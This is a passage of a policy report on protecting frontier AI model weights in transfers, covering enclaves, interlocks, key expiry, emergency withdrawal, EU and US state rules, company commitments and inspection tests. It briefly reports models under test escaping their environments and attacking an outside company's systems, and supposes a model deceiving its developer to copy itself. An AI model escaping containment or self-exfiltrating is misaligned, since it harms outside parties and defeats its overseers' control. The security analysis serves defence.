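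Hardware that never lets software read the weights would offer more protection. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, argues that keeping weights in such hardware could greatly reduce the opportunities for theft, but calls it "not a complete solution on its own". Until such hardware exists, a developer has to protect each serving site as if the transfer procedure had never taken place. If a version were stolen, the log would at least show which sites had received its key.

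### Slower releases and fewer sites

Replacing a model in an ordinary cloud service can be as simple as changing a setting. At air-gapped sites, according to the engineering blog tianpan.co (2026), each update needs a signed bundle, a new security review and a record of who has held the file.

If each of 400 approvals a year takes half an hour, the paperwork takes 200 hours, a trivial cost compared with training a leading model. Delay matters more. If staff discover a dangerous fault in a model on the day of its release, the corrected version will take 10 to 27 hours to reach 20 sites over the example link, plus the time for tests and approvals. A developer could shorten this with faster links or several chambers, but it would have to guard each extra chamber.

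Using several cloud companies adds work because they may offer different AI chips, each with its own form of attestation and perhaps a separate version of the model file. With three versions and ten releases a year, staff have to test and approve 30 files instead of ten, and every type of chip adds software to the approved list. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests keeping a model's weights in a few physical locations, partly so that outsiders could monitor the model's use. But developers have a commercial reason to spread the weights more widely, since one provider may not have enough chips to meet demand.

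Training one model across several sites would suffer most. A courier who takes 12 hours to deliver a 28-terabyte checkpoint averages a respectable 5.2 gigabits a second or so, but the receiving site has to wait 12 hours for each update. Sites that exchange updates every minute over a network do so 1,440 times a day, while a courier allows only one or two exchanges. Researchers would have to find training methods that tolerate such long gaps, or Thiergart and colleagues would have to conclude that long-distance links between enclaves can be made safe enough. They also list that as an open question, because even several encryption devices in series might not stop a state. In the meantime, the simplest answer is to build a single site large enough for the whole training run.

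### Moving or withdrawing weights in an emergency

A developer might need to move weights quickly because of a flood, a war or a break-in at the enclave. It might also need to withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. NIST advises organisations to consider the risk of requiring two approvals when public safety depends on an immediate response.

Withdrawal should need only one person, since stopping a model can't leak it. That person tells the key service to refuse further requests and tells the serving machines to shut down. A machine that has lost contact may keep running, so the developer can issue keys that expire. If the approved program has to repeat attestation every 24 hours and erases the key when it can't, the model stops within a day of withdrawal, even at a site that never receives the shutdown message. A one-hour limit would stop it sooner, but would also shut down every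 site if the key service failed for more than an hour. A single saboteur could also use the withdrawal procedure to stop everything, so two honest custodians should be able to restart the model quickly.

A copy on somebody else's closed network is harder to withdraw. OpenAI has no obvious way to switch off o3 remotely on Los Alamos's supercomputer, which isn't connected to the internet, so it would probably have to ask the lab to do it.

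Moving weights out in a hurry is more dangerous, because a thief also wants them moved out quickly. A full 28-terabyte checkpoint would also take more than six hours to send over the example link, which may be too long if the building is flooding. The developer can avoid the rush by storing an encrypted copy at a backup enclave in advance. In an emergency, any two of the five custodians can then combine their shares to rebuild the key, even if the other three are out of reach. If the custodians live in different cities, one disaster is unlikely to stop them all. The backup needs nearly the same protection as the original.

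Some emergencies won't match the plan, and staff will need an override that skips the waiting times and the schedule. The override should set off an alarm when used, like the emergency exits at a nuclear plant. It should still require encryption and allow only destinations that were on the register before the emergency began. Otherwise, an attacker could trigger a fire alarm to get staff to carry the weights outside.

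## What laws and company policies require, and what outside checks have found

The European Union (EU), California and New York have each written rules on how developers of the most capable models must protect their weights. None of these rules requires interlocked connections or any fixed procedure for moving weights between sites. The EU sets a goal and lists measures for reaching it. The two American laws mostly require a developer to publish its own security practices and follow them.

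### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" to give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity. The Act presumes a model has this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. It doesn't define "adequate", but a code of practice from July 2025 fills in much of the detail. Companies may follow the code or show in another way that they comply with the Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The European Commission's enforcement powers, which include demanding information and recalling a model, started on 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

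The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) calls for each company to define a security goal that specifies which attackers its protections should stop. The goal must include insiders and outsiders without state backing, and take account of how capable the company's models are. The code lists measures for meeting the goal, and a company that leaves one out must achieve the same objective by other means.

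Several of the measures directly concern transfers. The code calls for an internal registry of the devices and locations that hold a model's weights, a measure that ASIS International, an association of security professionals, includes in its summary. The code also calls on companies to encrypt weights in transit and in storage, keep the keys in a security chip, and raise an alert when someone copies weights to a device the company doesn't manage. Where appropriate, companies should run the model inside attested hardware. A developer could count an interlock towards these objectives, but the code does not call for one.

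The duty lasts until the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them. It therefore covers copies moving between the company's own buildings and copies at a cloud provider's serving site. It doesn't apply to a model less capable than one anyone can already download, since a thief would gain little from stealing it.

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Both laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and place most duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Neither law covers highly capable models trained with fewer operations.

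California's law and the amended New York text from the New York State Senate both require each large developer to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, its practices for securing "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". The wording is the same in both, except that New York requires the description to be "in detail". Neither law sets a minimum for these practices.

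The developer must then comply with its own framework. California can fine it up to $1 million per violation, and New York can fine it up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. If the developer promised in its framework that two people would approve every transfer of weights, a transfer with one approval would break the law. Almost no transfer would break the law if the developer promised only "appropriate" approval, so a cautious lawyer would choose that wording.

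A developer can also drop a promise, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. It may redact details whose disclosure would weaken its security, so outsiders may never learn the size of an outbound cap or how many people must approve a transfer. It must still describe the nature of each redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years.

Whether the laws apply at the serving sites depends on the word "unreleased", which neither law defines. It could mean the weights of a model that customers can't use yet, in which case the duty would end on release day, just as copies go out to 20 serving sites. It could also mean weights that the developer hasn't published, which would cover a closed model for as long as it stays closed. The second reading seems better, because both laws define a separate term, "deploy", for making a model available to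 others, and the weights clause doesn't use it.

On either reading, the duty falls on the developer. A cloud company that only hosts someone else's model has not trained it, so neither law directly requires the host to secure that copy.

The biggest gap in both laws concerns stolen weights. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, but a theft of weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer that found a complete copy of its best model on a foreign server would not have to tell either state under that clause until someone was hurt. A model that deceived its developer in order to copy itself might count under a different clause. The EU code is stricter. It requires developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, according to the law firm BCLP.

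| | EU code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of rule | Protection goal, with listed measures that a company may replace | Disclosure, and a duty to follow what the developer disclosed | The same |
| Transfers inside the company | Covered by the registry and the encryption measures | The framework must address unauthorised ones | The same |
| Third-party serving sites | Covered while the weights remain secret | Depends on the meaning of "unreleased" | The same |
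| Deadline for reporting a theft that injures nobody | Five days, if the breach is serious | None | None |

The two state laws may not last in this form. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that a presidential order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", and that these two could be prime targets. Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *Policy can still work on short timelines* (2026) reported in November that Representative Lori Trahan had instead proposed a federal minimum standard, which would normally leave states free to require more.

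### Who may move weights at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

By December 2025, twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had published safety policies for their most capable models, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Their public commitments deal more with who can access the weights than with who can send them elsewhere.

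Anthropic said in May 2025, when it introduced its ASL-3 protections, that access to model weights required authorisation from two people. OpenAI said in June 2024 that granting anyone access to the storage for its research models' weights required approval from several people, and that its research network could send data only to internet destinations on an approved list. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, included a security level at which nobody outside the core research team could access the weights on their own authority.

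Later versions of DeepMind's framework refer to RAND's levels instead. AI Lab Watch, a site critical of the companies' safety plans, reports that DeepMind recommends roughly SL4 for models that can do AI research with almost no human involvement, and roughly SL3 for models slightly below that. It also says that DeepMind repeatedly calls these levels recommendations and gives no details that would make the plans credible. Anthropic's standard is a firmer commitment, but the company made clear in its ASL-3 announcement that the standard is not meant to stop states that target it.

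All of these commitments would help against a lone dishonest employee. But approving a person's access is a weaker check than approving a transfer. An engineer given access to the storage for one transfer may later be able to send a different file to a different site, unless a second rule ties each approval to one file and one destination. None of these commitments specifies who approves a transfer to a particular serving site. The companies may well have such rules and prefer not to publish them.

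In December 2026, EconoTimes reported that Anthropic had created a 14-day waiting period before staff can use a newly trained frontier model for research. The wait resembles an airlock's hold between doors, but it doesn't restrict where the model's weights can be moved.

### The December 2026 report on security levels

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, attributes the rating to two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Retellings differ slightly. *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), on the Israeli news site ynet, gives the rating as "the third level or slightly below", while Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, puts the companies below level three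 in the summary and at or below it in the article. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, told the Financial Times that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

Anthropic disputed the assessments, saying that RAND had made them without access to the company's internal systems. Faisal quotes no reply from OpenAI. Reuters could not verify the newspaper's account and got no immediate response from either company.

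Anthropic's objection is partly fair, because outside reviewers can miss safeguards that a company doesn't disclose. They can also miss flaws in the safeguards it advertises, so the true level might be higher or lower than their rating. But the limits Anthropic sets on its own safeguards already put it below SL4. Those limits also exclude protection against sophisticated insiders, which may explain a rating just short of SL3.

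*Closing the AI Security Gap*, from the newsletter Attack Surface AI, similarly rates the leading companies at roughly SL3. EconoTimes points out that the rating applies to companies, not particular models. A company could therefore guard its newest weights better or worse than the rating suggests.

In April 2026 an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model on the day its limited release began. The Week's *AI arms race* quotes Anthropic as saying it was investigating entry "through one of our third-party vendor environments". The group reached a running model rather than its weights, so a rule about file transfers would not have stopped it. But it got in through an outside company's systems, and developers also rely on outside companies to host their models.

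In September, researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude. *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (CBS News, 2026) puts the team at three people. The attempt was part of a bug-hunting programme, according to *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026), so OpenAI learned of the holes from people who meant it no harm. Getting into a company's network is only the first step towards its weights, but it is still uncomfortable that such a small firm could take that step, because even an SL2 system on RAND's scale should resist a moderate effort by professionals.

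Models have also escaped from test environments. In July 2026, models under test at OpenAI reached and attacked an outside company's systems. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported further escapes by early August, according to *Reuters* (2026), a summary of a Reuters story in the Russian newspaper Ведомости.

By Mehta's account, Rosen told the Financial Times that better protection would require the companies to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their supply chains more tightly and give fewer employees access to sensitive information, all of which could slow their research. Rosen also wanted the government to share classified threat assessments with the companies. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thought the companies could do far more and "should frankly be required to".

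### Requiring a mechanism or a goal

A legislature that took Neuberger's advice could prescribe a mechanism, such as an interlock between every enclave and the outside. Or it could set a protection goal, such as making a foreign intelligence service unable to steal the weights, and let each developer decide how to meet it.

The case for requiring a mechanism is that an inspector can test it, as nuclear operators regularly test the interlocks on their air locks. Nobody has to judge how good a plant's security culture is. A developer would also know exactly what to build, and couldn't argue that it didn't have to build it.

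But a developer can obey such a rule and protect very little. A switch as fast as the e-Gap would satisfy any exclusion rule and still let a whole model out within two days. Mechanisms also become outdated. A law written in 2000 around the e-Gap would have required a physical switch, and six years later Microsoft was replacing that switch with software. Legislatures can be slow to make corrections. The RAISE Act passed in June 2025, received its final amendments in March 2026, and takes effect in January 2027, a period in which developers release several generations of models.

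A goal avoids both problems. It applies to a courier with an encrypted disk, a key service and whatever engineers invent next. But nobody can observe whether a developer has met it. A year without a known theft might mean that the defences worked, that no serious attacker tried, or that one succeeded undetected. If developers also set their own goal, as the EU code allows within limits, they have a reason to define it around attackers they can already stop.

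Regulators could instead require results that fall between the two and that somebody can measure:

- No more than a stated number of gigabytes leaves the enclave in a day, apart from approved transfers.
- No live connection ever exists between the enclave and an outside network.
- Every key release matches an approval for that file and that destination.

An interlock is one way to achieve the second result, and carrying disks by hand is another. The NRC sets a maximum leak rate for containments and makes operators measure it. The EU code comes fairly close to this approach by letting companies replace its measures, but the company initially judges whether a substitute is as good as the original, and most of the code's objectives have no number attached.

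This seems the best of the three approaches for weights, because a regulator can check the results while still letting the design change. But a thief will look for a route that nobody measures, such as a maintenance cable or a technician's bag. The regulator would also need to hire people to attack the enclave from time to time, by any route they choose.

### What an inspector can check

Somebody has to do the inspecting. The Commission can demand information from companies under the AI Act, and Hashim and colleagues report that proposals published in California in November 2026, which are not yet law, include independent monitors inside AI companies. A monitor of this kind could test most of the transfer procedure without ever seeing the weights:

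| What the inspector examines | How | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Switch state | Command both connections on at once, unplug a sensor, and measure whether any signal crosses | A fault that comes and goes, or a second cable that nobody mentioned |
| Transfer log | Compare it with a separate meter on the link | Data that left by another route |
| Approvals | Check every signature, and that two different people made them | Approvers who colluded or never read the request |
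| Key records | Match each release to an approval and to the chip's signed statement | A key that someone stole from a machine after its release |
| Registry of copies | Visit the listed locations and scan the company's network for others | Copies on machines that the company doesn't control |

The switch test should measure the link itself rather than the indicator, because an inspector who read only the display would have passed the door at Duane Arnold even though it was open.

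Intermittent faults are harder to catch. If an interlock fails in a fraction q of its cycles, the chance that it passes n tests in a row is:

(1 − q)ⁿ

An interlock that fails once in 100 cycles has about a 5% chance of passing 300 tests, so 300 tests without a failure are good evidence that the failure rate is below 1%. Even so, workers at Dresden cycled a pair of faulty doors about 300 times without finding a fault. At 200 transfers a year, a rate just under 1% would still mean about two failures a year. The inspector also needs a continuous record from the sensors, since an occasional visit will probably miss those failures.

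A log's accuracy depends on whoever keeps it. The developer can make later tampering visible by chaining the entries' hashes, as with checkpoints, and sending the latest hash to the inspector every day. This doesn't expose a transfer that nobody logged, which is why the separate meter matters.

Software can check all of the year's 200 signatures in seconds, but a valid signature doesn't prove that the approver meant to sign. The inspector can ask approvers whether they remember a request. But if a thief with stolen credentials forged two of the 200 approvals, and the inspector asked about 20 at random, the chance of picking at least one forgery would be only 19%. Sending every approver a monthly list of the approvals recorded in their name would be better.

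Employees may notice things that an inspector would miss, such as a colleague propping an interlock open to meet a deadline. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report that their company has broken the law, which includes violating its own published framework. It also requires large developers to give those employees an anonymous way to raise concerns. A developer that publishes specific transfer rules therefore makes it easier for its staff to report violations.

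Inspection also creates some risk. An inspector is one more insider with access to the enclave, so the test equipment should stay inside, and the report should leave by the same reviewed route as any other document. Notes on a faulty sensor, for example, could help a thief. California and New York already exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, and inspection reports would need similar protection.

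No inspection can rule out another copy elsewhere. Every test in the table would give the same result if someone had copied the weights before the first inspection or carried them out on a disk through a door without a meter. A company meets the EU code's condition for ending its protection of the model once it has securely deleted every copy in its registry, even if a thief still has one.
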